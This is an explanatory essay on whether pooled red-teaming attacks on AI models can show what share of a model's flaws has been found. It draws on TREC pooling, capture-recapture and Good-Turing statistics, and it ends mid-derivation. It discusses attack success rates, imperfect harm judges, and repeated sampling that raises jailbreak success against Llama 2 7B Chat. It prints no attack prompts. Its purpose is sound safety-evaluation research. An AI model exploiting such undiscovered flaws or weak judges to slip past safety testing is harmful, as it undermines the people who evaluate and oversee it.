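# Pooled relevance judgments in TREC as a model for pooled red-teaming of AI models, and why shared pools of attacks do not yield recall

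## Pooling in TREC and its counterpart in red-teaming

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly series of search-engine evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992. Research groups all receive the same documents and search requests, and they send back what their systems found. Assessors hired by NIST cannot read every document, so they use a shortcut called pooling. They read only the documents that the systems ranked near the top and judge whether each is relevant, and TREC scores the rest as not relevant.

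Red-teaming means attacking an AI model to find out how it can go wrong. As in TREC, many parties search a space too large for anyone to examine in full. Someone could pool all their successful attacks on one model and ask what share of its possible failures they have found. No published red-teaming programme appears to use TREC pooling by name, so the comparison is an analogy, and each part of it needs testing.

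### Documents, topics and judgments

*The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) lists three parts of a test collection: a set of documents, a set of information needs, and judgments that record which documents answer which need. TREC calls an information need a topic. A classic topic has a title, a short description and a longer passage on what makes a document relevant, so the standard is written down before any system searches. A run is one system's ranked output for all the topics.

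The first test collections, from the 1960s, had complete judgments, meaning that somebody had checked every document against every topic. That works only for small collections, and Soboroff (2010) put the limit at ten or twenty thousand documents in *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment*. The last fully judged retrieval collection Soboroff knew of dated from 1998 and had 43,000 documents and 60 topics.

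TREC began with collections of half a million to a million documents. Voorhees's *What Gets Measured Gets Done* gives about 525,000 documents and 50 topics for TREC-8, the 1999 edition, which makes some 26 million document-topic pairs. A full-time assessor judging one pair a minute would need more than two centuries to judge them all. NIST's assessors judged 86,830 pairs, a third of one per cent.

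*How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (Otero, Parapar and Ferro, 2023) explains that relevant documents are so rare that a random sample would consist almost wholly of irrelevant ones. The average TREC-8 pool held 1,736 documents per topic. If a topic had 100 relevant documents in the collection, a random sample of that size would contain, on average, a third of one. Pooling, which Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975, avoids this problem by using search systems to select the documents to be judged. The systems differ a great deal, but all are designed to rank relevant documents near the top.

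### How a pool comes together

In the procedure Soboroff and Awad describe, each group submits its runs and ranks them in the order it would like NIST to judge them. NIST decides how many runs per group it has the resources to judge and selects that many, following each group's ranking. It takes the top documents for every topic from each selected run, down to a fixed rank called the pool depth. It then merges these documents and removes duplicates, and assessors judge what is left.

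Suppose three runs, A, B and C, answer one topic, and the pool depth is 3. Run A's top three documents are d1, d2 and d3, run B's are d2, d5 and d1, and run C's are d6, d2 and d7. The pool therefore contains six different documents. An assessor reads all six and finds that d1, d2, d5 and d7 are relevant. Run A ranked d4 fourth. That document is also relevant, but it is outside the pool, so nobody reads it and it counts as not relevant.

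Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical case in which the collection contains eight relevant documents, four of them unread.

| Run | Relevant in top three | Precision | Recall, with four known | Recall, if eight exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
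| B | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| C | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Precision is exact here because the assessor read every document in each top three. Recall is off by a factor of two, but run B still beats run A by three to two in either column because each run's count is divided by the same unknown total. However, averages over many topics can shift if the pool missed more on some topics than on others, and a run gets no credit for finding documents like d4 below the pool depth.

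The pool's judgments can't be used to measure the recall of the whole pool, and are a poorer guide to it than to the recall of any single run. Measured against its own judgments, the pool has a recall of four out of four, and that figure would be the same whether the collection held eight relevant documents or eight hundred.

Pool depths have become more varied since the 1990s, when the usual depth was 100. The collections in *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), which come from a TREC track on searching across languages, used depths between 20 and 100, often with greater depth for runs that teams had marked as priorities. In the 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation, where systems search and then write an answer from what they find, NIST received 46 retrieval runs from 12 groups. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports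 that assessors had time to judge only each group's three highest-priority submissions, on 22 of the 105 topics.

In a multilingual track that same year, systems searched about four million news articles. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* that the pools included the top three documents from each retrieval run and the top three citations for each sentence of the submitted reports. Soboroff and Awad warn that pools shallow for the size of their collection can fill up with one kind of document and bias the scores.

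### What TREC wants from a pool

The original hope was that enough good and varied runs would catch nearly all the relevant documents, making the judgments "essentially complete". Soboroff says of the assumption that unjudged documents are not relevant, "Clearly it is not true." TREC's case for pooling therefore rests on something other than completeness.

In a set of lecture slides, Voorhees, who worked at NIST, lists objections to test collections, including "Recall is unknowable". Voorhees replies in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that the purpose is to compare systems, and that scores are relative, not absolute. A score has no meaning on its own and cannot be compared with a score from another year's collection. A collection should correctly rank systems that searched the same documents for the same topics.

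Those who give this reply concede that nobody knows the recall, but hold that a comparison doesn't require it. Otero and colleagues likewise argue that one can tell whether system A is better than system B without finding every relevant document.

In a later set of slides, *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees goes further and insists that the goal is to find an unbiased set of relevant documents rather than as many as possible. The two aims can conflict. In one test, an adaptive method directed a limited number of judgments to wherever relevant documents were turning up fastest. On one topic, a single run had 98 relevant documents in its top 100, and the method took a third of all its relevant documents from that run, at the expense of the others. The method found relevant documents effectively, but the resulting set was bad for comparing systems. Voorhees wants a collection to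 be fair to the systems that helped build it and also reusable, which means fair to systems that did not.

Practitioners of pooling do not promise that it shows what share of the relevant documents has been found, so red-teamers who borrow the method cannot rely on it to show what share of a model's flaws they have found.

### Red-teaming, success rates and coverage

The term "red-teaming" comes from the US military, which by the 1960s used "red teams" to play the Soviet Union in its exercises. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) quote a 2023 US executive order that defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". They found this definition too vague to work with. The exercises they reviewed differed in purpose, in who did the testing and in what the testers looked for.

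*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) breaks a test of automated attacks into a harmful request the model should refuse, an attack that rewords the request or changes the model's settings, a target system, and a judge that marks each response as a success or a failure. Papers usually report the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported this rate, but only 11 measured how varied the attacks were.

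The success rate measures how often attempts succeed, not how many different flaws they expose. A tester who targets the same flaw in 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 900 has a success rate of 90 per cent but has found only one flaw. Another tester who succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts, each time through a different flaw, has found 50 flaws with a success rate of 5 per cent.

Some red-teamers want something like a complete count, which they call coverage. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) say the main objective of red-teaming is "a comprehensive view of the entire 'harm surface'" of a model, which amounts to recall. Testers use taxonomies of harms to organise the search. Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house teams fall short because they are too uniform and rely on the developer's own categories, so they recommend large public exercises with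 a wide mix of people.

TREC's organisers also want varied contributors, but mainly so that the pool will be fair to later systems. Finding an attack in every category of a taxonomy shows that the testers covered their list, but not what share of the attacks in each category they found or what the list left out. Feffer and colleagues think it is impossible to understand a model's whole risk surface, and they describe testers under time pressure who kept returning to the areas where harmful output was easy to elicit.

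### The parts, matched one by one

Red-teaming already produces attacks that could be pooled. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard framework for automated red-teaming, compared 18 attack methods on 33 target models and defences, and public competitions collect attacks from many people. The parts of a TREC evaluation would correspond to those of a shared red-teaming exercise as follows.

| In TREC | In red-teaming |
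|---|---|
| The document collection | Every prompt or conversation that someone could send to the model |
| A topic | One forbidden behaviour that testers try to elicit |
| A retrieval system | A red-teaming system or a human team |
| A run | The attacks that one contributor submits for all the behaviours |
| Pool depth | A cap on the attacks taken from each contributor |
| A relevance judge | A harm judge, human or automated |
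| The pool | The merged successful attacks |
| A relevant document | A distinct flaw |

Topics in TREC correspond well to behaviours in red-teaming if the organisers write down what will count before testing starts. Runs also correspond to contributors' sets of attacks if every contributor attacks the same model with the same list of behaviours.

The analogy is weaker for the pool itself. A TREC pool exists before anyone judges it, and it includes many irrelevant documents. Red-teamers usually try their attacks on the model first and submit the ones that worked. Their combined submissions therefore correspond only to the relevant documents in a TREC pool, and the failed attacks are lost unless the organisers ask for them. Without those failures, nobody can tell whether a contributor who didn't report a given flaw tried to find it and failed or never tried.

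TREC's assessors disagree about which documents are relevant. Voorhees tested whether this matters by ranking the systems under different combinations of three independent sets of judgments for 48 topics. The order of the systems stayed much the same.

Harm judges give less reason for confidence. Wan and colleagues gave identical model outputs to eight automated evaluators from the literature. On 1,040 responses, all eight agreed that the attack had failed in 918 and succeeded in 10, and they split on the other 112. A pool of every response that at least one evaluator counted as a success would hold 122, and a pool that required unanimity would hold 10. A human annotator counted 48 successes. One evaluator scored the first of two models as more vulnerable (4.4 per cent against 1.9, a gap that was not significant after statistical correction), another scored the second as more vulnerable (7.7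 per cent against 3.5), and the human labels showed little difference. The evaluators were more consistent on large gaps, and all eight ranked one attack method far above the other. The human labels are only a reference point, because they came from a single person.

Judge errors also bias the success rate in a way that Chouldechova and colleagues write as a formula. If α is the true success probability, the expected success rate is

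TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Take a true rate of 4 per cent, and a judge that recognises 90 per cent of successes and wrongly accepts 3 per cent of failures. The measured rate is about 6.5 per cent, and over two-fifths of the entries in the pool are false. The error rates can differ between attack methods as well, because attacks built from nonsense text may draw rambling replies that a judge mistakes for compliance. That would distort even a comparison between contributors, which is the thing pools are supposed to be good at.

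TREC came close to pooling the output of AI models in its 2025 Million LLM track. Participants predicted which of more than a thousand simulated expert models would best answer a question. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to pool the top-ranked models' answers for human judging, which the organisers did not fully carry out. NIST supplied correct answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 graded the responses against them. The track was about expertise and did not involve attacks on the models.

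### Where the match breaks

A TREC document collection is a finite list, so recall has a definite value even when it is unknown, and somebody with enough money could find it by having every document read. No such list exists for prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of twenty tokens, not counting longer prompts, images or whole conversations. Without a list, nobody can draw the random sample needed to check a pool independently.

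Each document in TREC has a unique identifier, so when two systems return the same document, the duplicates can be merged by matching identifiers. Two red-teamers will rarely submit the same words, so someone has to decide whether their attacks exploit the same weakness. A rule that merges only closely matching attacks will count more distinct flaws than a looser rule applied to the same attacks.

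TREC has this problem in its own tracks where systems write text. Assessors list the "nuggets", single facts or questions, that a good answer should cover, and match each sentence of a submission to them. Soboroff and Awad report that this takes a lot of labour and does not produce a reusable collection, because new text does not match text that assessors have already judged. NIST planned a 2026 track, AutoJudge, to test ways to automate this work.

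TREC and red-teaming also differ in which step takes the most work. In TREC, the documents already exist and a system can easily rank a thousand of them per topic, so the scarce resource is the assessor's time. In red-teaming, somebody has to invent each attack, but an automated judge can score the result with little effort. Organisers can therefore judge whatever a newcomer brings. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) applies this approach to search, adding fresh judgments each time a system joins so that new systems do not lose credit for documents that nobody had read. But automated judging does not uncover attacks that no one has thought of. A later search system can retrieve a relevant document that every earlier system ranked too low, because the document is already in the collection, but someone has to write a missing attack before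 it can be pooled.

Attacks also have no ranking unless someone imposes one, whereas pooling to a fixed depth assumes that each contributor has put its likeliest items first. TREC faced this problem in 2002, in a task where systems made a yes-or-no decision on each document as it arrived. Soboroff explains that pooling was not an option, so the organisers had assessors work with seven search systems for a week, feeding judgments back as they went, and afterwards sampled the final output to see what they had missed. The organisers of a red-teaming pool could ask contributors to rank their attacks by confidence, or cap the number from each. Without either rule, whoever submits the most attacks will dominate the pool.

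Unlike the documents in a TREC collection, the model being attacked can change. A developer can update it overnight and close some of its weaknesses or open new ones, whereas a newspaper article that was relevant to a topic in 1999 is still relevant to it now. Even an unchanged model may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>. For p = 0.01, this is about 10 per cent after ten tries and 98 per cent after 392.

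Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because the researchers in one published comparison allowed their own method that many responses per request and a rival method only one. Those researchers then declared their method better, by 89 per cent to 31. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 harmful requests, without any added attack, to the model Llama 2 7B Chat. They sent each request fifty times, at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31 per cent for the same model and the same requests, with one reply per request, though it used a different judge. Whether a flaw gets into a pool therefore depends partly on how often someone tried, and contributors are comparable only if they had the same number of tries at the same version of the model under the same settings.

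## Theory: estimating what every contributor missed

If the contributors to a merged pool have found D distinct flaws between them, the model has at least D flaws, provided that every entry is genuine and nobody has counted a flaw twice. This lower bound needs no statistical assumption. The true total, N, may equal D or exceed it by any amount.

Recall measured against the pool is too high whenever the contributors missed anything. If the model has N flaws and the pool contains D of them, a contributor who found n flaws has a true recall of n/N. The organisers don't know N, so they can only calculate n/D, which overstates recall by a factor of N/D.

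To correct the figure, the organisers need to estimate N, which means estimating how many flaws no contributor found. Statisticians can infer that number from the flaws that contributors did find. Some methods use how often separate contributors found the same flaw, and others use how many flaws appeared only once. All of them must assume something about how the unseen flaws resemble the seen ones.

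### The overlap estimate

*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (Das, Kennedy and Jewell, 2021) traces the use of overlapping lists to the 1600s, when Graunt estimated the prevalence of plague in England. Laplace estimated the population of France this way in 1802, and Petersen applied the method to plaice in 1896. It is usually called capture–recapture, a name from field biology, where researchers catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

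In a red-teaming pool, team A's finds take the place of the marked fish. Say that team A finds n₁ flaws and team B finds n₂, with m flaws on both lists. Team B has then found a share m/n₁ of team A's flaws. If team B is as likely to find one of team A's flaws as any other flaw, that share should be close to team B's recall over all flaws, n₂/N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives

N̂ = n₁n₂ / m,

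where the hat marks an estimate. Suppose team A finds 60 flaws and team B finds 50, of which 30 are the same. Team B found half of team A's flaws, so its 50 are presumably half of all the flaws there are, and N̂ is 100. The two lists hold 80 distinct flaws, which suggests that the teams together have a recall of 80 per cent.

For this to work, the set of flaws must stay fixed while both teams search, so the developer must not patch the model in between. Every entry must be a real flaw, and whoever merges the lists must notice when two entries describe the same one. If 10 of the 30 shared flaws in the example went unnoticed, m would drop to 20 and the estimate would rise to 150. Team B's chance of finding a flaw must not depend on whether team A found it. Finally, at least one team must be equally likely to find every flaw. If team B meets this condition, it doesn't matter that team A's list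 is full of easy flaws.

The requirements of independence and equal ease cause most of the estimate's problems. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, cites the view that neither "can be directly tested". Two lists can't test them because they yield only three counts: the flaws that only team A found, those that only team B found, and those that both found. The estimate uses all three to work out N and the two teams' success rates, which leaves no count to check the result against.

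### What dependence does to the estimate

The size of the error is easy to derive if chance variation is ignored. Let p₁ be the share of all N flaws that team A finds and p₂ the share that team B finds, so that n₁ = Np₁ and n₂ = Np₂. If the teams' finds were unrelated, both would find a share p₁p₂. Let c be the difference between the share that both really find and this product. Statisticians call c the covariance of the two teams' finds across flaws. The overlap is then m = N(p₁p₂ + c), and substituting into the formula gives

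N̂ ≈ N · p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + c).

The estimate is right when c is zero. If the teams tend to find the same flaws, c is positive and the estimate is too low. If two teams have identical lists, then m = n₁ = n₂, so the formula gives the length of the list as the total number of flaws, and their recall appears to be 100 per cent however many they missed.

Positive dependence can arise through contact. In the Norwegian study's example from official registers, once the police and the labour inspectorate know of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably knows too, and reports it as work-related. Red-teamers who read the same published attacks would influence one another's lists in a similar way. Positive dependence can also arise without contact. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* points out that it also results from heterogeneity, meaning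 differences between individuals in how easy they are to capture.

Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. Das and colleagues imagine a population split equally between two regions, with one list that reaches 90 per cent of people in region A and 10 per cent in region B, and another list that does the reverse. The same thing would happen if two red teams divided the work. Suppose a model has 1,000 flaws, 500 in each of two categories of harm, and each team finds 90 per cent of the flaws in its own category and 10 per cent in the other. Each team finds 500 flaws. Together they find 910 distinct flaws, 90 of them found by both, so their true recall is 91 per cent. But the estimated total is 500 × 500 / 90, or about 2,778 flaws, which implies a recall of only 33 per cent.

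Applying the formula to each category separately solves the problem in this case. In the first category, one team finds 450 flaws, the other finds 50, and they share 45, which gives an estimate of exactly 500. The second category also gives 500. Das and colleagues build their method on this idea. They assume that two lists are independent among individuals who share the same recorded characteristics, and develop estimators that can handle many characteristics at once. Organisers of a red-teaming pool could record the category of harm, the language of the attack or the number of turns in the conversation. These records would help only if they captured whatever makes some flaws easier to find than others.

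### Two teams and a thousand flaws

Suppose a model has 1,000 flaws, of which 200 are easy to find and 800 are hard. Two teams search for them and never communicate. Each team finds any given easy flaw with probability 0.8 and any given hard flaw with probability 0.05. The average results are as follows.

| | Number | Each team finds | Both find | At least one finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 200 | 160 | 128 | 192 |
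| Hard flaws | 800 | 40 | 2 | 78 |
| All flaws | 1,000 | 200 | 130 | 270 |

The organisers see only the bottom row, without the 1,000. Their estimate is 200 × 200 / 130, or about 308 flaws. The teams have found 270, so the organisers would conclude that 88 per cent of all flaws have been found, when the true figure is 27 per cent. The bias formula gives the same estimate. Each team finds a fifth of all flaws, so p₁p₂ is 0.04, but the share found by both is 0.13, so c is 0.09. The estimate is therefore 0.04/0.13, or 31 per cent, of the true total.

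The teams worked in isolation, so stricter separation would not have helped. The dependence comes entirely from the difference between easy and hard flaws. Of the 130 flaws that both teams found, 128 are easy. The large overlap therefore shows that the teams searched thoroughly for easy flaws, but it is almost no evidence of how thoroughly they searched for hard ones.

If someone could label each flaw as easy or hard, the organisers could repeat the remedy for divided work. The estimates would be 160 × 160 / 128 = 200 easy flaws and 40 × 40 / 2 = 800 hard ones, both exactly right. However, the flaws are not labelled, and the 140 that only one team found include 64 easy ones and 76 hard ones. Even with perfect labels, the estimate of 800 would depend on just two shared flaws. If each team still found 40 hard flaws but they shared only one, the estimate would be 1,600. If they shared four,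 it would be 400. About one time in seven they would share none, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

If there were also 500 flaws that neither team could find, perhaps because they appear only in a language that nobody on either team speaks, the true total would rise to 1,500 and the true recall would fall to 18 per cent. Each team would still find 200 flaws, with 130 in common, so the pool would still hold 270 and the estimate would still be 308, however many such flaws there were.

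Das and colleagues state formally that, without additional assumptions, the lists are "completely uninformative" about the share of the population they have captured. Their method assumes that the lists are independent given the recorded characteristics, and that for every combination of those characteristics, some individuals have a chance of being on both lists. The 500 unreachable flaws violate the second assumption.

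### A lower bound from rare finds

A more modest aim than estimating N is to find a lower bound on it that is higher than D. Anne Chao, a statistician in Taiwan, derived the best-known bound of this kind. *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* (Chao, 1987) starts from the observation that estimates which assume all individuals are equally easy to capture are too low when that assumption fails. Her bound allows each individual its own chance of capture.

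Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, set out the derivation for species, and it carries over to flaws. Let T contributors search, and let flaw i have probability πᵢ of turning up in any one contributor's list. Write Q₀ for the number of flaws that nobody finds, Q₁ for the number that exactly one contributor finds, and Q₂ for the number that exactly two find. On average,

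- Q₀ is the sum over all flaws of (1 − πᵢ)<sup>T</sup>;
- Q₁ is T times the sum of πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)<sup>T−1</sup>;
- Q₂ is T(T − 1)/2 times the sum of πᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)<sup>T−2</sup>.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result in algebra, holds that for any two lists of numbers the sum of the squares of one, times the sum of the squares of the other, is at least the square of the sum of their products. The three sums above have exactly that structure, because the terms in Q₀ and Q₂ multiply to the square of the terms in Q₁. Rearranging gives a floor for the expected number of unseen flaws:

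Q₀ ≥ ((T − 1)/T) × Q₁² / (2Q₂).

Adding the right-hand side to the number of flaws already found gives the Chao lower bound on the total. In the thousand-flaw example, T is 2, and 140 flaws were found by only one team and 130 by both. The bound is 270 + ½ × 140² / (2 × 130), which is again 308. It matches the overlap estimate because the two formulas are the same when there are two contributors who find equally many flaws.

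The figure of 308 is a correct lower bound on the number of flaws, but as an estimate it is only about a third of the true total of 1,000. The organisers may conclude that at least 38 flaws remain on average, although 730 actually do. The bound equals the total when all flaws are equally easy to find, and falls further below it as their difficulty varies more. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) warns that Chao's bound will "severely underestimate" a highly heterogeneous population because it uses only the items seen once and twice. Adding a third team of the same kind would raise the bound in the example to only 378.

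Even as a lower bound, Chao's formula assumes that contributors are interchangeable, independent samples, which a red-teaming pool may not satisfy. The two teams that divided their work violated this assumption, and the formula gives them a "lower bound" of 2,778 when the true total is 1,000. Unequal skill can also make the result too high. If 100 flaws are equally easy to find, and one team finds 80 per cent of them while the other independently finds 20 per cent, the overlap estimate is correctly 100, but Chao's formula gives 156. Chao also recommended at least five rounds of sampling, which would correspond to at least five contributors.

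False entries also raise the bound, because a harm judge's mistake will usually appear on only one list. Thirty false successes, 15 from each team, would raise the bound in the thousand-flaw example from 308 to 356. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) describes the same problem in genetics, where sequences that occur once are often reading errors. Analysts often delete these sequences, but that removes the counts on which the bound depends.

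### What further contributors can and cannot add

Three teams give seven counts, compared with three for two teams. There is one count for the flaws that each team alone found, one for those that each pair of teams but not the third found, and one for those that all three found. The extra counts let us estimate how strongly each pair of teams depends on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* states the general rule that assessing the dependence among a number of sources always takes at least one more source.

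The number of flaws that nobody found is still unknown, so one assumption is still necessary. The usual assumption is that there is no "highest-order interaction". Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that, with two lists, this means the lists are independent. With three, teams A and B may depend on each other, but the strength of that dependence must be the same among the flaws that team C found as among those it missed. With four, the assumption concerns ratios of ratios of odds, and few people could judge whether it is plausible in a given case.

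For three lists, write n₁₁₀ for the number of flaws that teams A and B found and team C missed, and so on. The assumption gives

n̂₀₀₀ = n₁₁₁ n₁₀₀ n₀₁₀ n₀₀₁ / (n₁₁₀ n₁₀₁ n₀₁₁).

Suppose a third team with the same abilities joins the search for the original 1,000 flaws. On average, all three teams find 102.5 flaws, each pair finds 27.5 that the other team misses, and each team finds 42.5 alone. The pool grows to about 312 flaws, and the formula gives an estimated total of 691. That is much better than the two-team estimate of 308, but it still leaves out nearly a third of the flaws.

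The estimate is too low because the assumption is false here. The odds ratio, the usual measure of dependence, is 5.8 for teams A and B among the flaws that team C found and 10.5 among those that it missed. The organisers cannot discover this, because to calculate the second odds ratio they would need the number of flaws that everyone missed, which is what they are trying to estimate. Checking the model's fit would not reveal the problem either, because the model fits all seven counts perfectly.

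Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues use data on civilian deaths in the Kosovo war to show how much an estimate can depend on the choice of assumption. Four lists together named 4,400 people. The American Bar Association's list had 1,528 of them, Human Rights Watch's had 685, and 108 people were on both. If those two lists were independent, the two-list formula gives an estimate of 9,691 deaths. If instead there was no highest-order interaction among all four lists, the estimate is 16,941, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5,304 to 28,579. It is impossible to tell from the lists alone which assumption is right.

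Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues preferred to assume that the two lists were independent, because the organisations had interviewed refugees over similar areas and made no effort to seek out or avoid each other's witnesses. They also tried assuming a moderate positive dependence, which raised the estimate from 9,691 to 12,942. When nobody can justify an assumption, they advise that "no estimate of the population size should be produced". A red-teaming pool would need a comparable argument about how its contributors worked, and that argument has to come from outside the pool.

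Another approach models the heterogeneity directly by assuming that the items fall into a few classes and that the lists are independent within each class. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that this identifies the total only if there are at least twice as many lists as classes. Four teams would therefore be enough for the easy and hard flaws in the example, and with enough data a two-class model would recover the 1,000. But if the AI model also had the 500 flaws that nobody can find, the four lists would be the same, so the two-class model would fit them just as well and still estimate 1,000 flaws instead of 1,500.

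Additional contributors therefore help account for dependence that varies between them. For example, the counts will show if team C often finds flaws that teams A and B both miss. But adding contributors does not help with a limitation they all share, because the flaws beyond that limit are absent from every list. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes two standard remedies, which are to record every feature that affects capture, or to collect many lists and assume there is no highest-order interaction among them. Both extend a pattern among the observed items to the unobserved ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether red-teaming systems share such limits.

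### Missing mass

Another approach is to estimate the probability that the next find will be new, instead of the number of unseen items. This probability is called the missing mass. I. J. Good published a way to estimate it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose a tester has logged n successful attacks, and f₁ flaws appear in the log exactly once. Then f₁ of the attacks exploited a flaw that no other attack in the log did, and each of these would have exposed a new flaw if it had come last. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next successful attack exposes a new flaw, called the missing mass, is therefore f₁/n. With 10,000 successful attacks and 50 flaws seen once, the missing mass is about 0.5 per cent.

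The estimate needs no assumption about how many flaws there are or how unequal they are, which is a real advantage over the overlap estimate. It does need the attacks to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. For that case, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz: with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

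of the true missing mass. For 10,000 draws and 95 per cent confidence, this is about five percentage points. The guarantee thus allows a missing mass of up to about 5.6 per cent in the example, and bringing the margin down to one point would take more than 250,000 draws. These are worst-case figures, and the estimate will often be closer.

Many flaws can remain even when the missing mass is small. Suppose the 50 flaws that appeared once in the log came from a group of 5,000 rare flaws, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each draw. Their combined probability is 0.5 per cent, so in 10,000 draws the tester would expect to find about 50 of them, nearly always once each. If the group instead had five million flaws, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, the combined probability would still be 0.5 per cent, and the tester would still expect to find about 50, nearly always once each.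 The two logs would look alike, though one model would have about 4,950 rare flaws left and the other nearly five million.

An attacker may still find new flaws when the testers' missing mass is small. If it is 0.5 per cent, an attacker who searches exactly as the testers did has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing a new flaw with one successful attack, but a more than 99 per cent chance of exposing at least one over 1,000 successful attacks. An attacker with different habits may find one much sooner. If the attacker is never more than R times as likely as the testers to hit any given flaw, the attacker's missing mass is at most R times theirs. With R equal to 100, the attacker's missing mass could therefore be as high as 50 per cent. If the attacker can find a flaw that the testers had no chance of finding, no value of R is large enough, and the testers' results give no upper limit on the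 attacker's missing mass.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the Good–Turing statistic to language models that repeatedly generate items for a task, and uses it only to track how much the same samplers have left to produce. It also notes that grouping items by wording counts paraphrases as separate items, which inflates f₁, the number of items seen exactly once, and makes the estimated missing mass too high. Pools of attacks have the same problem whenever the organisers count one flaw as several.

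Red-teamers' attacks are also unlikely to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. Red-teamers learn which attacks work and reuse them, so a few flaws fill the log and f₁/n shrinks even if nobody has looked anywhere new. If a tester submitted every attack twice, no flaw would appear only once and the estimated missing mass would be zero. A prize for novelty would raise f₁/n, because contributors would hold back attacks on flaws that someone had already reported.

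### The chance of meeting an undiscovered defect

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same statistic to deciding whether to release software. They argue that a developer should care less about how many defects remain than about how many users will encounter one. Ten defects behind an obscure menu may affect fewer people than a single defect on the sign-in screen. They propose s/n as an upper bound on the probability that a user encounters an undiscovered defect, where n is the total number of times beta testers encountered defects and s is the number of defects encountered exactly once.

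They argue that a defect seen once might be a common one that happened to appear only once, or it might be one of a very large number of rare defects that testers will keep finding. Treating every such defect as one of the rare ones can only overstate the risk. This result holds on average, which is weaker than the word "bound" suggests. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, s/n averaged 0.293 against a true risk of 0.277, but it was at least as large as the true risk in only 53 per cent of the simulated samples. With 100 encounters, the share was 89 per cent. To get a limit that holds with high probability, a developer has to add a margin for chance, for which Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point to the known error guarantees.

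The conditions are stricter than for a list of known bugs. The encounters must be independent draws from the population of users, and the records must show how many users met each defect, as automatic crash reports do. Filed bug reports don't provide these counts, because people tend to file a defect once however many users have met it. An archive that covers many versions of the software also mixes different populations of defects.

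Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the bound holds even when some defects lie behind others, as when a program crashes at one step and never reaches the next. They reason that only users who get past the first defect can meet those behind it, so the hidden defects cannot affect more users than the first one does. They offer the bound only for the software in its current state, so it does not cover the software after a repair. If 10 per cent of users meet a well-known defect and the developer fixes it, those users can now reach parts of the program that no tester has run. The old s/n contains no information about what they will find there, so the developer needs a new sample.

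Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also contrast their bound with earlier work on fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many machine-generated inputs to make it fail. Fuzzing researchers compute the same s/n, but in their work it describes what the fuzzer is likely to hit. A red-teaming pool is closer to the fuzzer's log than to a record of ordinary use. An AI developer with records of harmful responses in everyday conversations could try to bound the share of users who will meet a new kind of harmful response. The bound would not cover people who set out to break the model, and it weights trivial and dangerous faults equally.

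### Accumulating chances of discovery

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask under what conditions continued testing and repair will eventually deal with every flaw. In each round of their model, testers report some of the attacks that still work, and the developer repairs the AI model against them.

Their central lemma follows one flaw. Suppose that in round t, given everything that has happened so far, the chance that the testers find the flaw and the developer repairs it is at least qₜ. The chance that it survives that round is then at most 1 − qₜ. Multiplying over the rounds, the chance that it survives them all is at most

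(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ) ≤ exp(−(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)).

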